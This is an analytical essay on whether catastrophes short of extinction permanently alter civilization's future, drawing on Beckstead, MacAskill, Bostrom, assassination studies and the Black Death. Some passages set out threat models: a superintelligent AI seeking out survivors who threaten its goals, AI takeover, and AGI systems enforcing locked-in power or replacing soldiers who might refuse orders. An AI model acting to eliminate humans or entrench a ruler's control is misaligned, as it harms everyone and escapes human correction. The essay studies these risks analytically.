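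The fourth mechanism is renewed war. A severe enough shock could end the long decline in violence between states while technology keeps advancing, as it might. Beckstead's example is the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of researchers. A similar program with later technology might cause a level 2 event. Terry thought Beckstead had missed a more direct route, in which one catastrophic biological attack drives another country to develop worse weapons or military AI to defend itself. Colin Rust, commenting on GiveWell's blog, where the essay first appeared, made the related point that crises cluster. His example was the First World War, which arguably helped cause both the spread of the 1918 flu and the Second World War.

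The last concern is careless decisions about dangerous technology. Beckstead thinks the risk of building a superintelligent AI with the wrong values would be much higher if less capable scientists built it in a violent world, under an authoritarian regime. He has similar worries about genetic enhancement and geoengineering. A civilization could make such a mistake even after its population and industry had fully recovered.

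The last three mechanisms seem the most plausible ways for an event that kills hundreds of millions of people to change civilization's course permanently, because none of them requires civilization to collapse. They do require the event to change who holds power or how states behave, and the death toll is a poor predictor of whether it will.

### The sapling

Beckstead compares civilization to a sapling whose keeper wants it to grow into a great redwood but has hardly any experience with saplings and doesn't know how they work. Even if the sapling survived losing 40 percent of its branches, or going without water for 20 percent longer than ever before, the keeper couldn't be confident that its later growth would be unaffected.

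This is a good argument against near-certainty about recovery. Anyone who puts the non-recovery probability at one in a million needs to know a great deal about how progress works, and the disagreement between Christian and Mokyr suggests that nobody does. But the comparison gives no reason to choose 2 percent over 0.1 percent or 20 percent, and the break-even rule depends on that choice.

The comparison is also a flawed guide to events of this size. Losing 40 percent of humanity would mean 3.3 billion deaths, while hundreds of millions of deaths would be about 1 to 11 percent. A sapling is a single organism, whereas many countries now have science and industry and can relearn them from each other. And someone who knew nothing about trees would be ignorant of good effects as well as bad ones, so they couldn't rule out that pruning helps.

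Laplace's rule of succession can estimate the chance that civilization fails to recover from a disaster, but the result depends on which past disasters count. After n successes and no failures, the rule puts the chance of failure next time at 1/(n + 2). Beckstead lists four past disasters: the Black Death, the two world wars and the 1918 flu. Counting all four as recoveries gives 1/6, or 17 percent. Counting none, because they were too early or too small, gives 50 percent. It would take 48 recoveries to bring the figure down to 2 percent. The rule also assumes at the start that every failure rate is equally likely, which implies a 50 percent chance of non-recovery before any evidence, and neither Beckstead nor anyone else in this debate believes that.

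Rodriguez estimates a 3 to 10 percent chance of non-recovery from disasters that kill at least 90 percent of people, which is a rough ceiling for smaller disasters. Rebuilding should be much easier after a disaster that kills 5 percent, so the chance of non-recovery should be well below her estimate, unless most of the danger comes from changes in power and values, which her estimate largely leaves out. For pandemics as a whole class, including those that kill billions, I know of no evidence that would push r far below the 1 percent break-even, so a dual focus is reasonable there. Lack of evidence is a much weaker reason to use 1 percent for the smallest level 1 events.

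### Warning shots and extra time

A catastrophe could also make the future safer, for example by serving as a warning. Beckstead replies that people draw narrow lessons from disasters. Advocates of biosecurity often invoke the 1918 flu, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Sören Mindermann objected on GiveWell's blog that a disaster caused by a failure of cooperation might teach the world to cooperate in general. Beckstead answered that failures to coordinate had probably played a major part in many devastating wars, but those wars hadn't done much for cooperation on climate change.

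A setback to industry might also leave more time to prepare for dangerous technologies. Beckstead thought it was hard to prepare decades ahead, because nobody knew yet what work would be needed, and that the quality of the people and institutions in charge mattered more. Mindermann pointed out that these might improve in the extra time too. Beckstead accepted this but saw no reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than social progress, since it could damage the sources of both. Because he expected civilization to be reasonably well prepared on its current path, he saw more room for a shock to increase the danger than to reduce it.

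That last step relies on his optimism about the path without the event. Someone who expected the world to manage a technological transition badly would have more reason to welcome a delay, though hundreds of millions of deaths would be an appalling way to get one. In the break-even rule, r should therefore be the chance that the event loses the future minus the chance that it saves it. Beckstead's considered judgment is that such an event would be bad for the future on balance, but he admits that he can't formally justify this.

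### Total risk and the next dollar

The break-even rule compares how much is at stake, but a funder also needs to know how much a given effort would achieve. Carl Shulman, who had reviewed the essay, agreed that the expected long-run harm from the two classes was often similar. But he noted that most institutions give no extra priority to extinction-level events, despite their long-run importance. Some of the worst cases, such as nuclear winter and the most extreme climate change, had almost no scientific literature. The best opportunities might therefore lie in reducing the extreme part of each risk.

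Beckstead replied that level 1 events were about as neglected as level 2 events. He said that at either level, engineered pandemics, loss of control of advanced AI, and the use of AI as a weapon or a tool of oppression all got far less attention than natural pandemics. Building shelters to help humanity survive an otherwise fatal disaster fitted Shulman's point best, but Beckstead's earlier research had found limited room for more work on them. Shulman called these good points and agreed that neglect was only one of several factors.

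*Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives a test for funders from this idea. Anyone who funds only work on extinction risk, for the sake of the long-term future, is assuming that a dollar is more likely to prevent extinction than any smaller catastrophe, even after the second probability is multiplied by how much that catastrophe would reduce humanity's chance of spreading to the stars.

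The economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, make the test more precise. They assume that governments have already spent their safety budgets to save the most lives now. The long-run good done by an extra dollar is then proportional to the percentage of future lives an event would eliminate divided by the percentage of present lives it would end. For extinction, this ratio is 1. Suppose an event kills a share f of humanity and has no lasting effect except a probability r that civilization never recovers. Its ratio is r/f, which matches extinction when r equals f. An event that killed 5 percent of humanity would therefore need a 5 percent probability of non-recovery to match extinction. If that probability were 2 percent, the ratio would be 0.4.

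*Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, an EA Forum review of the version published in 2025, objects that governments can't buy protection against one size of event at a time. Money for pandemic preparedness, for example, lowers the chance of mild, catastrophic and extinction-level outbreaks together. According to the review, this overlap makes it harder to prove either side right.

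### Populations that don't bounce back

Alexandrie and Eden also describe a mechanism that Beckstead didn't consider. If a mass death left farms and factories intact, its effect on birth rates would depend on why people have children. In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, survivors have more land each and can support more children, so the population eventually returns to its old size. If social norms determine family size, birth rates don't change and the population stays proportionally smaller for as long as the norms last.

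In a third model, named after the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, higher wages after the disaster have two opposite effects. Parents can afford more children, but time away from work costs them more. With standard values in the model, an initial population loss below about 13 percent leads to a smaller percentage loss in the long run, and an initial loss above that leads to a larger one. According to the EA Forum review, the ratio of long-run to initial loss peaks at just under 2.4 when the initial loss is roughly 35 percent, so the population would settle about 80 percent lower. Alexandrie and Eden warn against concluding anything beyond the possibility of such amplification.

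Thirteen percent of today's population is about 1.1 billion people, so even in this model survivors would partly make up for a loss of hundreds of millions. The model based on social norms has no threshold, because any number of deaths, even the 5,000 in the smallest event on the ladder, lowers later population in proportion. That model shows that population losses can last, but not that hundreds of millions of deaths would change civilization's course.

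Destroying factories along with people would make recovery less likely. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half of all capital, wages would stay the same in these models, and so would birth rates. Only a fixed supply of natural resources could then make the population grow back. Alexandrie notes in a later summary that even this would not work if the disaster destroyed the same proportion of resources.

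Smaller populations might also invent less. Geruso and Spears (2023) argue in *With a Whimper* that fewer people means fewer specialists and fewer new ideas, and that everyone can use each new idea. A smaller population also has less money for costs that don't shrink with population, such as deflecting an asteroid. At equal income per person, a 0.1 percent tax on 10 billion people raises twice as much as a 50 percent tax on 10 million.

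Their main concern, though, is population decline without any catastrophe. If women worldwide had 1.66 children on average, the American rate in 2020, each generation would be about 19 percent smaller than the last. Losing 5 percent of humanity would then make the population reach a given size only about seven years sooner. The drop in population from hundreds of millions of deaths looks minor next to a decline that may happen anyway.

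*Irrecoverable collapse* draws on both papers to argue that preventing a collapse without recovery may matter more than preventing extinction, and asks whether a second Scientific Revolution could be counted on. *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, another EA Forum essay, tries to measure how bad a collapse would be in "units of extinction". It assumes a constant yearly risk of collapse for a set number of years, until civilization can settle other stars and is much safer. With a risk of 0.1 percent a year and 40 years to go, civilization has a 96 percent chance of reaching that point. After a collapse, the easiest resources are gone, so the next civilization takes longer to get there.

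If the next attempt takes 16 times as long as the first, counting from 1945, its chance of success falls to 15 percent. The collapse is then (96 − 15)/96, or 0.84, times as bad as extinction. If the next attempt takes only 1.4 times as long, its chance of success is 84 percent and the collapse is about 0.13 times as bad as extinction. A commenter objected that the essay's conclusion depends on the numbers, and these results show that it does. The calculation also assumes that a collapse has happened, and doesn't estimate how often hundreds of millions of deaths would cause one.

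### The exception for AI

Beckstead says advanced AI is the most likely exception to his argument, because it might be about as likely to cause extinction as a smaller catastrophe. He quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought that enough people in bunkers would survive most disasters, but that a superintelligent machine could seek out survivors who threatened its goals. If extinction were half as likely as a smaller AI catastrophe, r would have to reach 50 percent for the two to matter equally.

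Shulman added that human extinction and the end of technological civilization are separate outcomes, and that an AI catastrophe is much more likely to cause the first than the second. In that case, most of the long-run loss would depend on how much less valuable the AI civilization was than the human one it replaced.

Both points are about AI systems that act on their own. When people use AI to cause a pandemic, the hazard is still a pandemic, so the break-even is closer to the 1 percent in the superforecasters' biological estimates, unless AI increases the likelihood of extinction-level pathogens faster than that of lesser ones.

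## The view that politics and timing matter more than the death toll

Several of Beckstead's mechanisms work through politics. On a third view, events change the long run in this way, by changing who holds power, what governments allow themselves to do, or which decisions become irreversible. An attack that killed 5,000 people at a critical moment could then matter more than a pandemic that killed 100 million at a quiet one.

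A formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* shows how this could be true. Let P be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. Write b for the world as it would otherwise be and x for the world after some action. The change in expected value is

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The left-hand term is the effect of changing the risk of existential catastrophe, and the right-hand term is the effect of changing how good the future is if humanity avoids one. For the world government formed to prevent bioterrorism, with K_b set to 1 and no other existential risks, the sum is 0.01 − 0.05, a net loss of 4 percent.

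The formula applies to events as well as actions. Suppose an attack kills 5,000 people and leaves P unchanged and close to 1, but has a 2 percent chance of leading to a permanent surveillance state that makes the future 5 percent less valuable. The expected loss is 0.1 percent of the future's value. A catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions and had a 0.1 percent chance of non-recovery would have the same expected loss. These numbers are invented, and the comparison depends on the 2 percent estimate and on the surveillance state being permanent.

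### How power could become permanent

The most detailed case that an event could change civilization's course permanently is William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He takes his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Since "much less" has no sharp boundary, MacAskill prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence. An effect counts as persistently path-dependent if it could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably makes the future better or worse.

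Almost nothing in history has been permanent. MacAskill replies that history could still settle into a lasting state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but ends up in one slot. He thinks the main causes of political change could disappear after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

| What has ended past regimes | How advanced AI might remove it |
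|---|---|
| Rulers die | Medicine extends their lives, or AI copies of them rule indefinitely |
| Successors hold different values | Rulers choose the values of the AI systems, and perhaps the children, that come after them |
| Institutions drift from their founders' aims | An AGI enforces the founders' constitution |
| People rebel | Machines do the work of police and soldiers, and surveillance exposes plots |
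| New technology upsets the balance of power | Little is left to invent |
| Rivals invade or compete | One power dominates the world, or defense becomes far easier than attack |

MacAskill's clearest example is enforcing a constitution. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal. It puts that AGI in charge of the police and the military, or builds every police and military machine to obey the constitution. It keeps copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody can destroy them all, and it reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions haven't drifted. MacAskill compares this to being able to ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's machines. This assumes that developers can give an AGI a precise goal and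 confirm that the goal doesn't change, which they can't yet do reliably.

The rulers wouldn't need these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". A regime can last forever this way only if its risk of losing power keeps falling. If the risk is 10 percent in every period, the regime has a 53 percent chance of surviving the first six periods, or 630 years, and no chance of lasting forever. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the chance of lasting forever is about 81 percent. Many past rulers used power to gain more power, and their regimes still ended.

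MacAskill says he isn't confident that any of these events will occur. He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction.

Concentrated power is not necessarily permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests some ways this could happen. Automated militaries could make coups more likely, and a country or company with a temporary lead could file patents on an enormous scale or shape regulations in its favor.

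*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examined six systems already in use, in countries ranging from the United States to China. Centralized systems under security and military institutions often escaped formal oversight, while nobody was clearly accountable for fragmented ones. This suggests that correction is often weak, though far from impossible.

### How a catastrophe could start the process

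Brian Tomasik, who writes mainly about reducing suffering, argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) that catastrophes make war more likely. War speeds up technology, makes governments more willing to take risks, and makes enemies less willing to cooperate. If AGI were within reach at the time, countries might race to build the first working version, and the winner would have little reason to compromise with anyone else's values. Tomasik guesses that the future after such a race could be 10 to 1,000 percent worse than after a slow and cautious approach, which is too wide a range to use in calculations.

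His main evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States employed more than 130,000 people to build the bomb during the Second World War. India's program followed its conflict with China, and Pakistan's followed its 1971 war with India. These cases support the step from war to weapons programs, but they all begin with a war, so they are not evidence that a pandemic or terrorist attack would lead to one.

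Tomasik also considers whether catastrophes could increase cooperation. In the Robbers Cave study of 1954, two hostile groups of campers came together when they had to solve a shared problem, and governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War. But he thinks conflict usually leads to more conflict. In a note added in 2015, he became less hopeful that preventing catastrophes would serve people who care only about reducing suffering, because some catastrophes might cause extinction and so prevent future suffering. He changed his advice but didn't withdraw his claims about war and compromise.

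Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes how fear could change civilization's course. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, from which humanity has never drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technological progress continues, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop small groups, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and motives vary so much that some people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He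 considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

Bostrom argues that if small groups could easily cause mass destruction, states might have to watch everyone in real time. He imagines a world in which people wear tags with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Public support could arrive suddenly. He expects that after the ruin of "a few great cities", people would accept jailing a hundred innocents for every real plotter.

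Bostrom quotes a warning that a surveillance system, once established, would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. He adds that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

Other writers go further than Bostrom in worrying that a single attack could bring permanent mass surveillance. He writes of several spectacular warning shots, and he doesn't judge whether surveillance would be good or bad overall. He even suggests that a carefully designed system, begun in a calm period, could reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse system from being set up in a crisis. His account of the Cold War also shows that fear doesn't always produce strong institutions. The superpowers and their allies lived with as many as 70,000 nuclear warheads, yet decades of effort achieved only limited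 disarmament. Surveillance by individual states seems a more likely response than a world government, since Bostrom sees states' power to monitor their own citizens growing much faster than global governance.

MacAskill argues that widespread surveillance could help a government prevent attacks with widely accessible bioweapons, and would also help that government stay in power. A leader who introduced surveillance to prevent attacks could therefore keep it to hold on to power.

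### What one death can change

Historians tend to write about the small events that mattered, which can make small events look more powerful than they are. In *Hit or Miss?*, the economists Jones and Olken (2007) avoided this problem by searching newspaper archives for attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They excluded coups, as well as plots that never led to an attempt. They found 298 attempts, 59 of which killed the leader, and focused on the 251 in which the attacker used a weapon.

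Jones and Olken then compared assassination attempts that succeeded with ones that failed. Luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds, but attempts are more common in troubled times, so a comparison with ordinary years would be misleading. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall early because bad weather had stopped him from flying and he had to catch a train. If he had stayed another 13 minutes, a bomb would probably have killed him. Before the attempts, countries where the leader died looked similar to those where the leader survived on seven of the eight measures checked, all except population size.

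Assassinating an autocrat made a move to democracy over the following year 13 percentage points more likely, compared with a failed attempt. The gap was 19 points after ten years but had shrunk substantially after twenty. The effect on later changes of leader lasted longer. From 11 to 20 years after the attempt, the share of these changes that followed the country's rules was 21 points higher where the autocrat had died. Killing a democratic leader made no measurable difference to institutions.

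The results for war were weaker. The success or failure of an assassination attempt didn't affect whether a new war began. In small conflicts since 1946 that were already under way, killing the leader raised the chance of escalation by 33 percentage points. There was also some evidence that it shortened large wars. Both findings come from small samples.

The death of one leader can change a country's institutions for a decade or more, which is good evidence that an event can have political effects without a large death toll. The study follows single countries for only twenty years, so it is poor evidence about permanent change. Its most useful result here may be that leaders' deaths changed institutions in autocracies, where one person had great authority, but changed little in democracies, where legislatures, courts and elections limited the leader. If AI concentrated power in fewer hands,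 chance events that affected those few people would matter more.

### Sarajevo

On 28 June 1914 a gunman in Sarajevo killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife. Within weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) reports the view that without the First World War the world might have avoided the Bolshevik revolution, the rise of Hitler and the Second World War. On that view, an attack that killed two people changed the course of the twentieth century.

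The contributors disagree about whether the war was coming anyway. Richard Ned Lebow thinks the assassination was essential. He argues that the balance of power was shifting against Germany, which within three years would have been unable to fight on two fronts, so Europe might have escaped the war if it had got through those years. Jack Levy draws the opposite conclusion from the same trend, arguing that German leaders could see their opportunity closing and would have created another pretext. William Thompson points to Europe's many other rivalries, any of which could have set off the war. Paul Schroeder asks instead what could have kept the peace, given how the great powers conducted foreign policy. He concludes that leaders would have found it almost impossible to do everything that avoiding war required.

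Historians have argued for over a century about what caused the First World War, and 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus as fragile and short-lived. Jones and Olken remark that, taken literally, their results suggest the war might have begun even if the archduke had survived. But he wasn't a national leader, so their data don't include the attack on him, and an average over many countries is weak evidence about the unusually tense summer of 1914.

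The Austro-Hungarian, German and Russian monarchies that fell during the First World War were never restored. The Soviet state, perhaps the war's most important political product, lasted until 1991. The share of these effects attributable to the assassination of Franz Ferdinand depends on how likely a similar war was without it. If that chance was 80 percent, the assassination raised the probability of war by only 20 percentage points and deserves a correspondingly small share of the blame. It may also have determined when the war began and who fought on which side, but nobody can say whether a war starting in 1917 would have left the world better or worse off.

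### September 11 and the anthrax letters

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, about one in every two million people then alive. Congress authorized the use of military force within days, and presidents of both parties later relied on that authorization to fight groups that had played no part in the attacks. The Department of Homeland Security and federal airport screening have long outlasted the emergency that led to them.

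Other changes did not last. President Obama banned the CIA's coercive interrogation methods in 2009, and Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. The United States drove the Taliban from power in 2001, but they returned in 2021. Some of the powers governments gave themselves after the attacks were reversible, though reversing them took many years of court rulings, elections, reporting and leaks.

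Several developments that people associate with the September 11 attacks had other causes too. Regime change in Iraq had been official American policy since 1998, and Goertz and Levy note that some scholars trace the 2003 invasion to the end of the Cold War. Digital surveillance would probably have grown anyway as phones spread and storage became cheap. China, which was not attacked on September 11, built one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems.

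A week after the September 11 attacks, someone began posting letters that contained anthrax spores. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. American spending on civilian biodefense rose from several hundred million dollars a year to several billion. In 2002 Congress tightened the rules on who could hold dangerous pathogens, and in 2004 it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines. The stricter rules and a larger biodefense industry have lasted, but the sense of urgency faded. A plan to vaccinate up to half a million health workers against smallpox stalled in 2003 after reaching about 40,000.

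Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the anthrax letters from that of September 11. The government had also begun to stockpile drugs for such emergencies in 1999, so some growth in biodefense was already under way. It is also unclear whether the new spending made people safer in the long run. It paid for vaccines and better detection, but it also increased the number of people who worked with dangerous pathogens, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's own biodefense laboratory.

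Both attacks, like Sarajevo, are famous because so much followed them, and many attacks with similar tolls changed very little. The three cases show that a small number of deaths can lead to large political changes, but not how often this happens. None of the three permanently changed who controls the world, although none happened when the technology for permanent control was close.

### Why the timing could matter

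Suppose that a technology for lasting control has a constant yearly chance λ of arriving, and that an emergency government stays in power for D years. The chance that the technology arrives while the government is in power is 1 − e^(−λD). If λ is 0.1 percent, that chance is about 1 percent for a ten-year emergency. In August 2025 MacAskill cited a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045, or roughly 7 percent a year. At that rate, the chance that AGI arrives during a ten-year emergency would be about 52 percent, roughly fifty times as high, though AGI wouldn't automatically give the government permanent control.

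A small group might find emergency powers easier to keep if AGI arrived during the emergency. Governments have always needed large numbers of soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and some of those people refuse. Automated forces would remove that check. A larger attack could make this outcome less likely. If it destroyed chip factories and data centers, it might delay AGI until after the emergency had ended, whereas an attack that killed a few thousand people would leave the AI industry intact.

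Rapid AI progress could also make a catastrophe less damaging. MacAskill expects that AI systems could predict and manage disease, floods and droughts much better than governments do now. Emergencies might then be shorter and give governments less excuse to claim special powers. He lists better disaster management as a reason that future regimes would be more stable, which would help good and bad governments equally.

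After a much larger disaster, AI could preserve knowledge. A model stored on surviving computers could explain how to farm or repair a generator. It could also answer follow-up questions, which might help the people Rodriguez worries about, who have only read how to do something. But it would need electricity and working chips, which would be scarce after a collapse. Tomasik also doubts that a lack of knowledge would be the main obstacle. He thinks survivors could relearn how to build industry from written records, but is less sure they would have the necessary resources or social organization. AI might therefore help most after disasters that leave power grids and institutions partly working.

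### Would the effects wash out?

The most serious objection to the third view is that almost any event changes the details of history, but very few change its long-run value. An attack affects who meets whom, which children are born and who wins the next election, so after a few centuries every living person might be different. But if nobody has a reason to expect those changes to be better or worse, they don't alter the expected value of the future. A small example comes from Jones and Olken's study, in which three-quarters of assassination attempts fail. Failures may slightly reduce the chance of democracy, so an attempt whose result is still unknown has at most a modest effect on average.

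Some forces might also return history to the same path after a disaster. Tomasik discusses the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that societies that include many people in government innovate more. If they are right, such societies would tend to control the long-term future whatever disasters happened. Tomasik isn't convinced, partly because China combines advanced technology with authoritarian rule. He thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that people's choices now could decide whether countries compromise over AGI.

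MacAskill replies that effects fade over time only while the causes of change keep operating, and that advanced AI might stop those causes. He also thinks the direction of some effects is predictable. People who seize dictatorial power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to defend a moral view against open criticism. A shift toward dictatorship is therefore bad in expectation, even if nobody can predict what a particular dictator would do.

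He adds that extinction may be less of a special case than the objectors assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together these figures would reduce the long-run loss from human extinction by about 75 percent, if the replacements were as good as humans. This is the least certain part of his reply, since Tomasik guesses there is only about a 10 percent chance that another species would colonize space after human extinction, and neither man has much evidence.

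The reply shows that political effects could last, but not that a mass casualty event would make them last. The third view is therefore most convincing for the years when someone could plausibly turn temporary power into permanent control. Outside that period, evidence from assassinations and September 11 suggests that many political effects would fade. The death toll still matters on this view, because more deaths would usually cause more fear and give governments a better excuse for drastic measures.

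### Where the three views disagree

Much of the dispute is about four questions. History offers some evidence on two of them, whether institutions rebound and whether political effects last. The answers to the other two, about supply systems and the possible size of AI-enabled events, depend more on present technology.

| Question | Only near-extinction matters | Hundreds of millions of deaths could be enough | Politics and timing matter more |
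|---|---|---|---|
| Do institutions rebound after mass deaths? | Yes, given enough time | Probably, but nobody understands progress well enough to be sure | They may, but with different people in control |
| Do modern supply systems lower the threshold? | Not by much, because survivors can use leftover stocks and relearn old skills | They could, if breakdowns turn a large death toll into a collapse | Mainly by creating shortages that justify emergency powers |
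| Do political effects last? | They fade over the centuries | Some could, through war or authoritarian rule | Yes, if they coincide with a chance to make control permanent |
| How large can AI-enabled events be? | Crucial, because only events that kill nearly everyone count | Important, because events well short of extinction count too | Less important, because a small attack could be enough |

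## The Black Death and the institutions that followed it

The Black Death, the plague pandemic that reached Europe in 1347, is the best historical test of whether institutions rebound after mass deaths. It killed a larger share of Europeans than any later war or epidemic, but the survivors kept their own rulers, unlike many peoples of the Americas after 1492. The disease also left buildings, tools, livestock and land intact, so researchers can study the effect of the deaths without separating it from the effect of physical destruction.

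### How many people died

Estimates of Europe's losses between 1347 and 1352 run from about 30 to 60 percent of the population. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), a review of the research, uses about 40 percent.

Nobody counted the dead at the time. The 40 percent figure is an average of estimates for 274 places, which Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama describe in *Pandemics and Cities* (2020). For 177 of these places, historians have worked out a percentage from sources such as wills, tax records and tombstones. For the rest, *Pandemics and Cities* converts weaker evidence into numbers. It assigns a town 5 percent if the sources described it as "spared" and 80 percent if they described it as "decimated". Where only the clergy death rate was known, it divides that rate by 1.08, because clergy died slightly more often than other people.

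Good records survive mostly from parts of England, France, Italy and the Netherlands, and historians have often applied the death rates found there to places with hardly any records. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, tested this practice with pollen. Medieval grain farming needed a lot of labor, so if half the rural population had died, lake and wetland sediments from the following decades should contain less cereal pollen and more pollen from the shrubs and trees that take over abandoned fields. The researchers compared the century before the plague with the century after it, using 1,634 samples from 261 sites in 21 regions. They checked the method in Sweden and Poland, where payments of a papal tax give independent evidence of population, and the pollen agreed with the tax records.

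Grain farming shrank sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. In much of central and eastern Europe, and in parts of Ireland and Iberia, it held steady or grew. This is strong evidence against a uniform loss of 50 percent, but we can't use it to calculate a death rate for any region, because migrants may have kept good fields in use. The pollen records average only one reading every 58 years, and the team had no usable regional data for the Low Countries or for central and northern England. Jedwab and colleagues put Spain's losses at 50 to 60 percent, but the pollen suggests that farming in parts of Iberia continued or expanded.

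### How long recovery took

Jedwab and colleagues matched the death rates to population figures for 165 cities, which held 60 percent of western Europe's urban population in 1300, to test whether the cities that lost more people stayed smaller. By 1400, each additional 10 percentage points of mortality was associated with 8.7 points less population growth since 1300, so the cities had recovered very little of the loss. By 1500 the gap had shrunk to 2.8 points, and from 1600 onward there was no reliable difference.

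Mortality had almost nothing to do with a city's size or trade. This matters because the comparison would be misleading if the plague had killed more people in cities that were already declining. Mortality depended more on how soon the disease arrived from Messina, the Sicilian port where it entered Europe, and on whether the outbreak peaked in summer, when the fleas that carried it were most active. Venice lost 60 percent of its people and Milan 15 percent. When the economists used only the differences in mortality that came from timing or from distance to Messina, the estimated short-run losses were similar. The long-run estimate based on distance was a loss of 6.8 points for every 10 points of mortality, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero but makes full recovery somewhat less certain.

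Cities refilled mainly through migration. Barcelona regained its old population in 5 years, Lübeck in 10 and Venice in 25, much faster than births alone would have allowed. (The economists' review gives Florence's recovery time as 30 years or less in one passage and many centuries in another.) Migration also emptied villages. More than 1,300 disappeared in England between 1350 and 1500, and abandonment was more common in counties with lower mortality, because people left for places where workers were scarcer and wages higher.

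The regressions compare badly hit cities with lightly hit ones, so they can't show when Europe as a whole recovered. If every city had ended up at half the size it would otherwise have reached, the results would look the same. Europe's total population returned to its old level by about 1600. Making up a 40 percent loss over 250 years implies average growth of only 0.2 percent a year. At 1 percent a year, it would have taken 51 years. Recovery was slow partly because the plague kept coming back, and in many regions the population went on falling until about 1450.

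Geography and trade predicted which cities recovered. Among cities with the same mortality, coastal cities and members of the Hanseatic League, a trading network of northern European towns, grew back faster in the first 50 years. By 1500, cities where old roads crossed also had an advantage. Soil suited to potatoes began to help in the seventeenth century, once Europeans grew the crop widely. The number of people left in a city after the plague made no measurable difference. Some places never recovered, such as Winchester, which had 5,000 to 8,000 inhabitants before the plague and 3,000 in 1377. Across the whole sample, a city's rank in 1300 explains only 56 percent of the variation in rank in 1600.

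### Wages and labor law in England

The plague made English workers poorer at first. Crops rotted in the fields, prices rose 27 percent between 1348 and 1350, and real wages fell by about 20 percent. From 1349 the government also capped pay, under rules known as the Statute of Laborers. According to Jedwab and colleagues, the caps worked well in the 1350s and less well afterwards. Each landlord benefited if the others obeyed the law, but could get his own harvest in by secretly paying more. Real wages returned to their pre-plague level only in the 1380s, then rose until the middle of the fifteenth century and fell again when the population grew after 1500.

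Serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's estate and obliged them to work for him or pay him fees, did not return. About half of the English population were serfs in 1300, 35 percent in 1400, and only a few thousand people by 1500. The historian Mark Bailey studied 28 manors and found that serfdom declined sharply from the 1350s, mainly because peasants left estates with bad terms. Formal grants of freedom and organized resistance mattered less, although high taxes and lords' demands for their old dues provoked a major revolt in 1381.

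People probably gained less than the rise in wages suggests, because income per person rose less. Weekday holidays increased from between 20 and 27 a year to around 40, so people may have worked fewer days. Some may have chosen more leisure, but the historian John Hatcher argues that regular work was hard to find. Clark (2001), in *Microbes and Markets*, found no sign that the plague changed the efficiency of English farming, which suggests that it changed how the English divided their harvests much more than how they produced them. He also found that the return on capital fell from 10 percent to 5 percent during the fourteenth century, but this decline seems to have begun around 1300, so the plague probably didn't cause it.

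### Opposite results in eastern Europe and Egypt

In eastern Europe, lords imposed or tightened serfdom after 1500, and it lasted into the nineteenth century. A shortage of workers gives lords more reason to use force, but it also gives workers better places to run to. Runaway serfs in the west could find work in towns, while the east had fewer and weaker towns. The political scientist Margaret Peters adds that western kings could pay for armies with taxes and loans, whereas eastern rulers needed nobles to fight for them and gave the nobles control over the peasants in return. Western demand for eastern grain later made forced labor more profitable.

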